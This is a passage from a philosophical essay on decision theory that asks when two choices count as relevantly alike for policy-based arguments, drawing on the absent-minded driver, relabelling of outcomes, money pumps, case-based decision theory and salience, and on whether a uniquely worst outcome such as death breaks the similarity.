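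The theory predicts this result, but the result is not strong evidence for the theory. Raising *P* from 4 to 12 also raises what a player loses by cooperating with a defector from 3 to 11, so people who were simply afraid of being exploited would cooperate less even if they never thought about similarity.

The ratings are more directly relevant to the theory. In the prisoner's dilemmas, 64.5 per cent of players who rated their partner in the upper half of the similarity scale cooperated, against 46.8 per cent of those who rated their partner in the lower half. However, players gave the ratings after they had chosen, and the experimenters did not manipulate similarity. Players who had just cooperated may have given higher ratings because they liked to think that their partner was the same sort of person.

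An earlier experiment of Fischer's, with 215 undergraduates, avoids this problem because it induced high or low similarity between the players. In a game with a threshold of 0.63, cooperation was 59 per cent under high similarity and 33 per cent under low. With a threshold of 0.8, the figures were 34 and 25 per cent. Perceived similarity therefore seems to make people more cooperative, especially when the threshold is low, though the results don't show whether they are right to cooperate. It is less clear how people judge similarity. In the 2023 experiment, the similarity ratings correlated at only 0.37 with the number of identical guesses that the partners had seen each other make.

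## What makes two decision situations relevantly alike to the agent?

The woman who passes the doughnut shop on Tuesday and again on Wednesday doesn't face exactly the same situation, because the date has changed and perhaps the weather and the queue have too. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler point out in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* that no decision problem repeats exactly if its description includes the exact time. Yet any two situations also have something in common, as buying a doughnut and buying a house are both purchases. No two situations would be relevantly alike if every difference counted, which would make policy-based arguments impossible. But if any resemblance were enough, a policy-based argument against buying a doughnut would also apply to buying a house.

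The argument needs a test for which differences count. Two situations might be alike if the agent cannot tell them apart, if a relabelling turns one into the other, if she describes them in the same way, or if the same reasoning applies in both. All these tests are defined from the agent's point of view, because a policy is no use to her unless she can follow it. Suppose the baker doubles the sugar on Wednesdays and tells nobody. This matters to the woman's health, but it can't guide her choice, because she can't follow the policy "buy only on low-sugar days". She may notice that the baker has changed his apron, but that gives her no reason to buy or to abstain. A difference counts only if she can detect it and it bears on what she should do.

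The agent's mistaken beliefs also affect which situations are relevantly alike to her. Suppose the doughnut shop displays a "last day" sign all year and she believes it every morning. Each time, she reasons that one doughnut can't start a habit because there will be no more. The mornings are alike to an observer, who knows she is wrong each time, but they are also alike to her, because each seems to be the last.

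### Situations that the agent cannot tell apart

Game theorists use the term "information set" for a group of points in a decision problem that the agent can't distinguish when she reaches one of them. Her strategy must prescribe the same act at every point in the group. The best-known example is in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home on the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he takes neither exit, he must stay at a motel, which is worth 1. He knows he is absent-minded and that, when he comes to an exit, he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

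If he plans to leave the highway, he will do so at the first exit and get 0, so he plans to keep driving and get 1. When he comes to an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, because his plan takes him past both. Leaving therefore seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice what he gets by driving on.

But he has an even chance of being at the second exit only if he drove past the first. If he follows this reasoning wherever it applies, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. Piccione and Rubinstein note that his thinking becomes circular once he sees this. He would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first exit, so he should drive on. His reasoning is self-undermining, and he can't defend it by saying that next time will be different, as the fool might. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, a wiki entry, adds that the link between his two decisions comes from his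 poor memory alone and needs no outside predictor.

To anyone with a map, the two exits differ in the respect that matters most. The driver knows that they differ, and his uncertainty about which one he has reached affects his calculations, but he can't deliberately choose one action at the first exit and a different one at the second.

He can do better by tossing a biased coin at each exit. If he continues with probability *p* each time, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². From the bar, the policy is worth

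4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. But the puzzle returns when he reaches an exit. Under this policy he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so Piccione and Rubinstein give him a probability of 3/5 of being at the first. If he now picks a new *p* for the rest of the trip, it is worth

(3/5)(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*p*),

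which is greatest at *p* = 1/3. He would like to change his plan, although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect to learn. The only policy he would not want to change in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, and from the bar that is worth only about 1.19.

This calculation assumes that he will use the new *p* again if he reaches another exit. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider the opposite assumption, that his "twin-self" at a later exit will follow the original plan whatever he does now. Leaving and continuing are then both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find each assumption somewhat intuitive but think neither is universally valid.

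Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox, because planning the trip and acting at an exit call for different considerations. According to Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, they require that the driver use the same coin at both exits and that his present choice be the best one given his choice at the other exit. Only continuing with probability 2/3 meets both conditions. Schwarz objects that a driver who is sure he will use this coin at the other exit should be indifferent between all coins now, so it is hard to see how he can be sure he will use it.

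An evidential theorist treats choosing a coin at one exit as excellent evidence of choosing it at the other, so she does not hold the other choice fixed. But she may still disagree with the plan made at the bar. If the driver continues with probability *p*, he reaches the second exit *p* times for every time he reaches the first, which suggests a probability of 1/(1 + *p*) for being at the first. The expected payoff she calculates is then (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is greatest at about *p* = 0.53. A commenter on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a forum post about Aumann and colleagues' article, objects that this counts a trip twice if it reaches both exits, although the trip has only one payoff. To avoid this, Schwarz gives each possible trip its objective chance and, if it reaches both exits, divides that chance equally between them. The expected payoff is then 4*p* − 3*p*² again, and the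 driver keeps to his plan.

That remedy has a drawback. In a related problem, Piccione and Rubinstein show that an agent who assigns probabilities in this way will accept a bet each time someone offers it, although the bets together give her an even chance of gaining $1.10 or losing $2. So if the driver knows that two situations are indistinguishable, he can infer that one policy must serve for both, but not which policy he should follow.

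Indistinguishability is much too strict as a general test of relevant similarity. The woman at the doughnut shop can tell Tuesday from Wednesday by looking at a calendar. If that were enough to make the days relevantly different, anyone could escape a policy-based argument by checking the date.

Gradual change is also a problem for the test. Quinn's self-torturer can't tell neighbouring settings of his dial apart by the pain alone, but he can easily tell 0 from 1000. Information sets cannot represent this, because they divide situations into separate groups and treat all those in a group as indistinguishable. Piccione and Rubinstein mention another case that doesn't fit, in which a driver recognises the first exit when he is there, but at the second doesn't know which one he has reached.

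### Relabelling

The woman can tell Tuesday from Wednesday, but swapping the names of the days would change nothing she cares about. Relabelling makes this idea precise.

Let a decision situation have a set of acts *A*, a set of states *S* and an outcome *o*(*a*, *s*) for each act *a* and state *s*. The agent has preferences over the outcomes, and *P*(*s* | *a*) is her probability for state *s* if she does *a*. A second situation has acts *A*′, states *S*′, outcomes given by *o*′ and probabilities given by *P*′. A relabelling consists of three one-to-one matchings: *f* from *A* onto *A*′, *g* from *S* onto *S*′, and *h* from the outcomes of the first situation onto those of the second. They must satisfy three conditions:

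1. *o*′(*f*(*a*), *g*(*s*)) = *h*(*o*(*a*, *s*)), so that matching acts in matching states have matching outcomes.
2. The agent prefers *x* to *y* in the first situation if and only if she prefers *h*(*x*) to *h*(*y*) in the second.
3. *P*′(*g*(*s*) | *f*(*a*)) = *P*(*s* | *a*), so that matching states are equally probable given matching acts.

If the outcomes are uncertain, condition 2 must also apply to gambles. For someone who maximises expected utility, this means the utilities in one situation must equal those in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Any reasoning that uses only what these conditions preserve must then recommend matching acts in both situations.

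Suppose that a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cyclic preferences are the standard target of money pumps, which *Money-Pump Arguments* describes as a way of getting people to pay for something they could have kept for free. On three occasions she gets an offer to exchange what she has: "C for A", "B for C" and "A for B", where the first letter is what she would receive. Each exchange would give her something she prefers to what she gives up.

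Now apply the rotation that turns A into C, C into B, and B into A. Her preferences change as follows:

| Her preference | After the rotation | Does she have this preference? |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | C over A | Yes |
| B over C | A over B | Yes |
| C over A | B over C | Yes |

The rotation also turns "C for A" into "B for C", "B for C" into "A for B", and "A for B" into "C for A". We match accepting with accepting and refusing with refusing. Accepting "C for A" gives her C, which the rotation turns into B, the result of accepting "B for C". Refusing "C for A" leaves her with A, which the rotation turns into C, the result of refusing "B for C". The other pairs work in the same way. Nothing is uncertain, so there is only one state and condition 3 holds trivially. The offers therefore match, and if her preferences alone give her a reason to accept one, they give her the same reason to accept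 the others.

The rotation fails with ordinary preferences. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, then a one-to-one matching of the three outcomes with themselves preserves her ranking only if it matches each outcome with itself. So "A for B" and "B for C" don't match if each situation includes her whole ranking. But they do match if each situation includes only the two outcomes on offer, because A can then be matched with B, and B with C. How much of her ranking we include matters especially if one outcome is worse than all the others.

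If we describe situations only by the outcomes on offer, we can find similar ones almost everywhere by relabelling. Suppose the woman prefers eating a doughnut to going without, and phoning her mother to not phoning. Both situations have two acts with certain outcomes, one of which she prefers, so they match perfectly. But the harm she suffers from repeatedly eating doughnuts is no argument against phoning her mother. Relabelling leaves out the content of the outcomes, which may be what connects one choice to another. For example, a habit of eating sweet things connects her choices about doughnuts to her choices about cake, but not to her choices about phone calls.

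In other cases the test is too strict. If a gamble has a 20 per cent chance of success on Monday and a 21 per cent chance on Tuesday, no relabelling matches the two exactly, even if nobody would treat them differently.

The rotation also leaves out history. By her third offer, the woman may already have made two exchanges. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies an assumption called decision-tree separability, on which the merits of the options at a choice depend only on what can still happen from there. On that assumption, her earlier exchanges make no difference. *A confusion about preference orderings* notes a related assumption, that we describe outcomes coarsely enough for past trades not to affect whether she wants the next one. If she distinguishes "A, which I have had all along" from "A, which I got back after three exchanges", there are more than three outcomes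 and the rotation no longer covers them all.

### Linked decisions

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, states two principles that come close to the relabelling test. Under one of them, the principle of irrelevant outside details, identical agents who face identical choices with the same utilities and probabilities will make the same decisions, however their problems came about. Armstrong's example is someone who has forgotten her life before an experiment but still has her preferences and knowledge. It seems she shouldn't pay to recover those memories just to help with her present decision.

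Armstrong's principle of irrelevant inside details applies to agents whose decisions are linked, meaning that some combinations of decisions can't occur. For example, two identical copies who get the same offer will either both accept it or both refuse it. Under this principle, agents should decide the same way in two situations if the setup, the possible linked decisions and each agent's utility from every linked decision are the same, and all the agents know this.

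In one of Armstrong's examples, a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one person is created, who is equally likely to be Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, two otherwise identical people. If it lands tails, both are created, in separate and identical rooms. Everyone who exists can pay £*x* for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If everyone buys, an altruist who cares about average wellbeing gets −*x* from heads and 1 − *x* from tails. Her expected value is ½ − *x*, so she will buy at any price below 50p. A selfish Beauty who cares about whichever version of herself exists after heads, but only about herself after tails, gets the same utilities. By Armstrong's principle she should also buy below 50p, although her motive is different.

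For another pair of agents, the expected utilities match only after rescaling. For an altruist who adds up everyone's wellbeing, buying is worth ½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2. A Beauty who doesn't care what happens if only Snow White exists gets −*x* with probability ¼, 0 with probability ¼ and 1 − *x* with probability ½. For her, buying is worth ½ − 3*x*/4, which is half as much. Halving all the utilities doesn't change which option is best, so both should buy at any price below about 67p.

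Armstrong expects a causal decision theorist to object that this principle seems to assume evidential theory. It leaves out the outcomes in which one copy buys and the other doesn't, which lets an agent treat her copy's decision as changing with her own. The definition of relabelling above is open to a similar objection. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and that a machine waits until you have chosen and then fills or empties the closed box with the same reliability. The acts, the outcomes and the probabilities given each act are identical, so the two situations match under the definition. But a causal theorist takes both boxes from the predictor and only the closed box from the machine, because only the machine responds to her choice. She will want a relabelling to preserve causal relations as well.

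Armstrong replies that any agents, including causal ones, would want others and their own future copies to follow his principle. He suggests that selfish agents could think of it as a deal that benefits all of them if they all keep to it. This is a good reason to recommend the principle, and to bind oneself to it in advance if one can. But the causal theorist can want all her copies to follow the principle and still deny that this gives her a reason to follow it once her decision can no longer affect theirs.

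### Describing situations in the same way

In everyday decisions, most people sort situations under headings such as "a treat", "an emergency" or "just this once", rather than thinking about states and outcomes. They often make their rules in the same terms. So perhaps two situations are relevantly alike if the agent puts them under the same heading.

Grouping situations under one heading can create ties between them that wouldn't otherwise exist. On Ainslie's account of willpower, a lapse does harm by damaging a person's confidence that she will keep to her rule. If she thinks of birthday cake and office doughnuts as different things, eating the cake may not affect her confidence about the doughnuts. Grouping also matters in organisations. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation of forgetful decision-makers on which the "agent" is an organisation whose members act at different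 times. If it has to keep its instructions simple, one instruction may have to cover situations that its members could easily distinguish.

However, descriptions are too easy to change to settle whether two situations are relevantly alike. The woman could describe Monday's doughnut as breakfast and Tuesday's as a reward for getting up early. If likeness depended only on description, this would make the two situations relevantly different, even though nothing about the doughnuts, her health or her future temptations had changed.

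The same words can also hide important differences. Armstrong describes two nationalists in different countries who each believe "my country right or wrong". They would describe a war between their countries in the same way, but they want opposite results. The woman in the earlier example loses 200 if she eats more than ten doughnuts. "Just one more" describes both her second doughnut and her eleventh, but only the eleventh causes the loss.

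### Applying the same reasoning

Schwarz gives a more promising reason for treating the driver's two exits alike. If she picks a particular coin at the first exit, she will pick it again at the second, because the reasoning and evidence that led her to it will still be available. He assumes that she can't choose between coins at random and that her reasoning doesn't go wrong. His argument explains why indistinguishable situations are alike, and it also applies to many situations that the agent can distinguish.

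It suggests leaving a difference that the agent has noticed out of her reasoning and checking whether the reasoning still supports the same act. If the woman thinks that a doughnut will give her pleasure and do her no noticeable harm, the date plays no part in her reasoning, and Wednesday is relevantly like Tuesday. If she is buying a doughnut because she feels faint and needs sugar, her faintness does play a part, and the reasoning doesn't apply on days when she feels well.

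We can state her reasoning more or less generally, which makes it hard to say which situations are alike. "Do whatever brings more pleasure than harm" applies to every doughnut and to most other things in life, so it would make nearly all situations alike. "Buy the glazed one on the left at 8.14 this Wednesday" applies only once, so it would make none alike. The check works best on the considerations that actually persuaded her, without which she would not have bought the doughnut. She may not know exactly what these were, and she has an incentive to make them sound more specific than they were.

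This test also changes the policy-based argument. In the case against the fool, the likeness of two situations was supposed to show that his reasoning would recommend the same act in both. If being alike simply means that the same reasoning applies, that step is trivial, and the objector has to show directly that the fool's reasoning applies in both situations. Relabelling can sometimes show this. If the fool reasons only from his preferences and probabilities, and a relabelling matches the situations, then his reasoning must apply in both. If he also reasons from what the outcomes are or how they come about, the objector has to compare those as well.

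Even if the same reasoning is available in both situations, it may not reach a conclusion. Schwarz points out that a driver who follows causal theory must work out what she would choose at an exit before she can decide what to choose at this one. Suppose she has no coin to toss. If she expects to leave at any exit she reaches, she must be at the first, so she should continue and then leave at the second for a payoff of 4. But once she decides to continue, she is equally likely to be at either exit, and leaving is worth 2 while continuing is worth 1. So each decision gives her a reason to make the other. According to the forum post on the driver, no choice meets Aumann and colleagues' conditions in this case, although the best plan from the bar is still to continue.

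### Learning from similar cases

People also often judge an act by how well it turned out in similar situations. Gilboa and Schmeidler make this the basis of case-based decision theory, first published in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). They think that for many decisions, such as choosing a nanny, listing every possible state and outcome is unnatural. Parents are more likely to ask how each candidate did in previous jobs, and to give more weight to jobs with families like their own.

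In the theory, a case consists of a past problem *q*, the act *a* that someone chose, and its result *r*. The agent's memory is the set of cases she knows about. She gives each past problem a similarity *s*(*p*, *q*) to her present problem *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each result a utility *u*(*r*). The value of an act is then

*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*) *u*(*r*),

where the sum runs over all the cases in her memory in which someone chose *a*. She chooses the act with the highest total.

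Gilboa and Schmeidler apply this to President Clinton's decision about whether to intervene militarily in Bosnia, where supporters cited the Gulf War and opponents cited Vietnam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gives the Gulf War a utility of 10 and a similarity of 0.4, and Vietnam a utility of −8 and a similarity of 0.6. Sending troops is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−8) = −0.8. If he remembers one case of doing nothing, with a utility of −2 and a similarity of 0.3, doing nothing is worth −0.6, so he does nothing. If his advisers persuade him to lower Vietnam's similarity to 0.5, sending troops is worth 0, so he sends them.

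The zero point of the utility scale matters here, unlike in expected utility theory. With the original similarities, adding 2 to every utility raises the value of sending troops to 1.2 and the value of doing nothing to 0, which reverses the decision. In this theory, a positive utility means the result was good enough to be worth repeating.

As in policy-based arguments, whether two situations are relevantly alike depends on how the agent sees them. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a voter who would agree, if asked, that the Korean War was similar to Bosnia, but who doesn't think of it himself. In their theory, the Korean War's similarity is therefore zero for him. Similarity can also hold between acts. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) extends the theory so that an agent can judge an act by the results of similar acts, as someone might use her experience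 of cake to judge a doughnut.

But this kind of similarity does not link agents' choices. One family's experience with a nanny may be very informative to other parents, even if the families choose independently. By contrast, Carlsmith's perfect copy makes the same choice as you, but it has no results to report before you choose.

The numbers also have different meanings in the two theories. Multiplying all the similarities by the same positive number changes none of the theory's recommendations, so a similarity of 0.8 does not mean that two people have an 80 per cent chance of choosing alike. Fischer's theory of cooperation needs such a probability, and doubling it could make a player cooperate instead of defect.

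Graded similarity also doesn't sort situations into kinds, as a policy must. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow it to be intransitive, so each situation in a long series may be very similar to the next while the first is not at all like the last. They also allow one situation to be more similar to a second than the second is to the first. Relabelling does divide situations into separate groups, within which a policy can treat every situation alike. If one relabelling matches situation 1 with 2 and another matches 2 with 3, combining them matches 1 with 3, and reversing a relabelling always gives another relabelling.

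A person who learns only from similar cases can therefore overlook the consequences of her policy. Suppose the loss of 200 in the example of the 100 shop visits comes only after the last visit. A woman who has bought *n* doughnuts accurately remembers *n* cases in which buying was worth 1, all with a similarity close to 1. By the formula, buying another is worth nearly *n*, while abstaining has always been worth 0. The value of buying therefore rises with each doughnut she buys.

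## How can a uniquely worst outcome break the similarity?

The objector to the saver's operation treats death as just the lower-ranked outcome in one choice, like going without the doodad in another. The objector is right if we describe each situation only by its available outcomes. The saver can live with less money or die, and the shopper can have the doodad or go without it. A relabelling that matches death with going without the doodad preserves the saver's and the shopper's preferences.

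The saver therefore needs a description that includes her whole ranking of outcomes. She reasons that death is worse than anything else that could happen to her, which nobody can check by comparing only two outcomes. If her reasoning were just "take the better of these two", it would also support buying the doodad.

### Why the worst outcome stays in place

Suppose two situations include the same full list of outcomes. Let *h* be the part of a relabelling that matches these outcomes, and let *D* be an outcome that the agent ranks below every other.

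1. Suppose that *h* matches *D* with a different outcome, *E*.
2. Because *h* is one-to-one and covers the whole list, it must match some outcome *X*, other than *D*, with *D*.
3. She prefers *X* to *D*. Since *h* preserves her preferences, she must also prefer *h*(*X*) to *h*(*D*), which means that she prefers *D* to *E*.
4. But she prefers everything else to *D*, so she prefers *E* to *D*. She can't prefer each of two outcomes to the other, so *h* must match *D* with itself.

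The proof requires that nobody can prefer *D* to *E* and also *E* to *D*. *Money-Pump Arguments* derives this from its definition of preference, on which preferring one outcome to another means ranking the first at least as high as the second and not ranking the second at least as high as the first. The proof doesn't require the rest of her preferences to be transitive, or the list to be finite.

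Matching acts must also have matching outcomes. So if an act in the first situation can lead to *D* and no act in the second can, that act has no match. The probabilities have to agree too, so an act with a 1 per cent risk of *D* can't match one with a 2 per cent risk.

With ordinary preferences, this proves more than the saver wants. Every outcome in a finite ranking without ties stays in place, so a doughnut is as fixed as death. The saver's test distinguishes her operation from the doodad, but it also distinguishes one doodad from another that she values slightly less.

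### Adding a worst outcome to a cycle

The worst outcome is special only if some of the others can change places, as they can in a cycle. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, A, B and C are cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. You can't taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and in those cases you prefer less sugar. But you can taste the difference between A and C, and you prefer the sweeter cup. So you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rotation that turns A into C, C into B, and B into A makes the offers "C for A", "B for C" and "A for B" alike.

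We can add a fourth cup of coffee, D, that would kill you, so that you prefer the other three to it. If the rotation leaves D where it is, it still preserves all your preferences, because "A over D" becomes "C over D", and similarly for the others. So if none of the three trades can lead to D, they are as similar as before, and pointing out that D would kill you doesn't weaken a policy-based argument against them.

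If accepting "A for B" carries a 1 per cent chance of D, that trade is no longer relevantly similar to the other two, although those two are still similar to each other. You can then refuse "A for B" and accept the other two without treating similar cases differently.

Whether a trade can lead to D also depends on what comes after it. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes the standard money pump, in which you start with A and get the same three offers in order, each only if you accepted the one before. The third now carries a small fee, so accepting it would leave you with A−, which is slightly worse than A but which you still prefer to B.

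Suppose you know all this in advance and work backwards from the last offer. You would accept it, so accepting the second offer would leave you with A−. You prefer C to A−, so you would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first would therefore leave you with C, which you prefer to A, so you accept it and stop there.

Their example contains no worst outcome, but we can add one by giving the third trade a risk of D large enough that you would refuse it. Accepting the second offer would now leave you with B, which you prefer to C, so you would accept it. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave you with B too, and since you prefer A to B, you would refuse it. The risk reverses your first choice, even though it is two steps away and you would never take it. If you considered each trade in isolation, the first would seem as attractive as before.

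However, a trivial cost can also break the similarity. Suppose the pump has its fee but not D. You prefer A to two of the other three outcomes (A− and B), and C to two of them (A and A−), whereas you prefer A− only to B, and B only to C. A relabelling could therefore at most swap A with C, or A− with B. But the first swap would reverse your preference for C over A, and the second would reverse your preference for A− over B. So every outcome stays in place, and the first trade no longer matches the third. This is true even if the fee is a penny, which nobody would accept as a relevant difference.

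Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also discuss John Cantwell's money pump, which has a fee for each of A, B and C. The rotation works again there because it can map each fee to the next. Whether a relabelling works therefore depends on where the fees fall, however small they are, and the saver needs a further reason to think that death makes a difference that a penny doesn't.

### Shared risks and equally bad outcomes

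If accepting any of the three trades carries the same 1 per cent risk of D, and refusing carries none, the trades are alike again, and the worst outcome now strengthens the policy-based argument. Someone who takes an independent 1 per cent risk of death a hundred times has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of dying along the way. Similarly, if the woman has to cross a dangerous road to reach the doughnut shop, the danger doesn't make Tuesday different from Wednesday.

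In real life, almost everything carries some risk of death. A car might hit the shopper on her way to buy the doodad. So the saver has to say that her own risk of death is much greater than the shopper's and depends much more on what she does, not just that her choice could lead to death.

If someone thinks that drowning and dying in a fire are equally bad and that nothing is worse, a relabelling can exchange these two outcomes, so a choice that risks one can match a choice that risks the other. The same proof, applied to the pair, shows that a relabelling can't exchange either for anything better, so a choice that risks drowning still doesn't match one that risks neither. To separate the operation from the doodad, the saver needs death to be among her worst outcomes, though not necessarily the only one. Uniqueness matters when we compare two dangerous situations, because if drowning is even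 slightly worse than dying in a fire, the exchange fails.

The exchange may also be possible if an agent can't compare the two outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes indifference from a "preferential gap", where the agent neither prefers one outcome to the other nor is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has such a gap between dying and betraying her closest friend, and ranks both below everything else. Then neither is uniquely worst, and relabelling her ranking can exchange them, although she would deny that they are equally bad.

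A ranking may also have no lowest outcome. If a man cares only about money and could gain or owe any amount, adding $100 to every outcome preserves his ranking. This shift maps every debt, however large, to a different outcome.

### Worst and best

The same proof with every preference reversed shows that a relabelling must match a uniquely best outcome with itself. Suppose we add to the coffee cycle a cup, T, that would cure every illness you have. A trade that might lead to T is then as unlike the others as a trade that might lead to D. So if the saver can treat a choice as different because it could lead to death, a gambler can do the same with a choice that could win the jackpot.

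*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) considers choice without probabilities and places three conditions on an agent's preferences. Improving an act's outcomes must not make the act worse, and the preferences must not change when states are renamed or when one state is split into several with the same outcomes. The paper proves that preferences meeting these conditions depend only on each act's worst and best outcomes. For example, an act that yields 0, 5 and 5 in three possible states is just as good as one that yields 0, 0 and 5.

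The paper's rule compares the worst outcomes first and uses the best ones only to break ties. But an agent who compared the best outcomes first would also satisfy the three conditions, so those conditions don't explain why the worst outcomes should have priority. That priority reflects a cautious attitude, which the saver may have but the gambler may lack.

If the agent maximises expected utility, an outcome's distance from the others matters more than its rank. Suppose that three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 8, and a uniquely worst fourth is worth 7.9. Replacing a certainty of 8 with a 1 per cent risk of the worst outcome, and 8 otherwise, lowers expected utility by only 0.001. If the worst outcome is instead worth −1,000, the same risk lowers it by about 10. A 1 per cent chance of a jackpot equally far above 8 would raise it by the same amount.

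Unlike a jackpot, death ends the series of choices. If the saver refuses the operation, she will have no later doodads to resist, and a policy of saving will do her no good. An objector who wants her to consider all her future choices should recognize that she will face them only if she survives. But death matters here because it is final, not because it is the worst outcome. Someone who considers years of torture worse than death would still have choices to make during them.

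### Does the worst outcome attract attention?

Situations are relevantly similar when the agent sees them as alike. If the saver never thinks of a risk of death, it can't affect her reasoning, no matter where she ranks death. Her reply therefore also relies on the psychological claim that death is salient enough to change how she deliberates. There is good evidence that salience affects choices, but most of it doesn't concern worst outcomes.

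The economist Thomas Schelling made salience important in game theory with *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He gave people problems in which they could succeed only by matching the answer of a partner they couldn't talk to. When the task was to name heads or tails, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from this group would match about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if they tossed coins. Schelling used the term "focal points" for answers that people can coordinate on in this way.

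Swapping heads and tails leaves the payoffs unchanged, yet people treated the two answers very differently. So salience can lead people to distinguish acts that are structurally alike. The saver needs a different result, that people notice a structural difference between two situations because one of them contains the worst outcome.

The economist Michael Bacharach's theory of frames is closer to what she needs. A frame is the set of concepts an agent uses to think about her situation. For example, someone choosing among ten wooden blocks can decide to pick the one with a wavy grain only if she notices the grain. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* applies framing to people who act against their own better judgement. On this approach, two shoppers with the same ranking might face different situations because one thinks of the purchase as a treat and the other as a threat to her rent.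 But any feature can enter a frame, and the theory gives no special place to the worst outcome.

Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller (1997), in *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games*, studied salience between opponents. One player hid a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and the other could open one box. In equilibrium, both players choose each box with a probability of one quarter, which gives the seeker a 25 per cent chance of success. The choices were far from even:

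| | First box (A) | Second box (B) | Third box (A) | Fourth box (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

With these frequencies, a seeker paired with a random hider would find the prize about 32 per cent of the time. The hiders would have done better to choose the last box, where only 11 per cent of the seekers looked. They presumably wanted to avoid an obvious place. B is obvious because of its label and the two end boxes because of their position, which left one box, and many hiders and seekers chose it.

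In one version of an earlier experiment by Rubinstein and Tversky, the boxes were labelled A, A, B and A, and the seekers had to avoid a mine instead of finding a prize. Of these seekers, 36 per cent chose the A in the middle, as did 35 per cent of the players who hid a prize in the same row. The two roles are structurally alike, because in each the player wins if the opponent has picked a different box. The word "mine" seems to have made little difference to how people chose.

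This is weak evidence against the saver's psychological claim, since a mine in a classroom game doesn't frighten anyone. The game also has only two outcomes, winning and losing, so it can't show whether people pay more attention to the worst outcome than to the best. And the players' options, the boxes, stood out to them, whereas the saver's claim is about an outcome that stands out.

According to *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (2012), people give extra weight to possibilities in which the payoffs of their options differ strikingly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you can do nothing or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 99 per cent chance of winning $2. On average, the gamble gains you $0.98. But the loss is more salient than the win. If you give the win only half its normal weight and rescale so that the weights add up to 1, the loss gets a weight of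 about 2 per cent. The gamble then seems to lose you about 2 cents on average, so you turn it down.

The theory predicts the same distortion for good outcomes, so the effect is not just a tendency to dwell on the worst outcome. Suppose you have a 1 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing $2. The gamble loses you $0.98 on average, but the distortion makes it seem to gain you $0.02, so you take it. The theory's basic conditions leave open whether a loss stands out more than an equally large gain, but one can add the assumption that it does.

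There is also evidence that a bad option can affect a choice between two better ones. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) describes how adding an inferior third option, which people rarely choose, makes them more likely to pick whichever of the other two is more like it. The effect is robust when the options consist of numbers. But the third option has this effect because it resembles a better one, and people can decline it. The saver's case is different, because she fears death for how terrible it is and can avoid it only by spending her money.

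None of these findings shows that people notice the worst outcome more than an equally extreme best one. Plausibly, most people notice a serious threat of death, but the saver can say that she has noticed hers without relying on a general law about attention.

### Are higher stakes a different reason?

The objector may grant that the saver has noticed the threat of death but deny that the threat matters. On this view, death only raises the stakes, which makes a reason stronger without making it a different reason. A bet worth taking is still worth taking when we multiply the utility of every outcome by a thousand. The definition of relabelling supports the objector, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number preserves likeness.

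Adding a risk of death makes one outcome far worse and leaves the others as they were. Unlike multiplying every value by the same positive number, this can change which act the same preferences support. Suppose that a doodad is worth 1 to the saver and that she loses 50 if she buys it and then gives in to temptation later. If she gives in with probability *r*, buying the doodad has an expected value of 1 − 50*r*. This is better than not buying only if *r* is below 2 per cent, so to justify buying the doodad she must be confident that she will resist later.

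Now suppose the operation is a loss of 10 for her, giving in later is still a loss of 50, and death without the operation is a loss of 1,000. Even if she is certain to give in, she should have the operation, because it leaves her at −60 rather than −1,000. She may still believe that she will hold back, but the case for the operation doesn't rely on this belief, so her reasoning is not self-undermining.

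If the operation is less effective, the forecast becomes important again. Suppose it reduces her risk of death by *k*. Treating the costs as simply additive, the operation is worthwhile if

1,000*k* > 10 + 50*r*.

If *k* is more than 6 percentage points, the operation is worthwhile whatever she does later, and if *k* is less than 1 point, it never is. Between these values, it depends on how likely she is to give in. With *k* at 2 points, for example, she should have the operation only if that probability is below 20 per cent. Death is her uniquely worst outcome in all these cases, but in this middle range she has to rely on a forecast of her own behaviour, as the shopper does, and the objector can challenge that forecast.

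The unequal risks of death rule out a relabelling, but the objector may still have a good argument. Similarly, the principle of irrelevant inside details in *Anthropic decision theory* specifies only when agents should decide alike, not when they should decide differently. The objector can still point out that the saver and the shopper both rely on the thought "I shall hold back next time".

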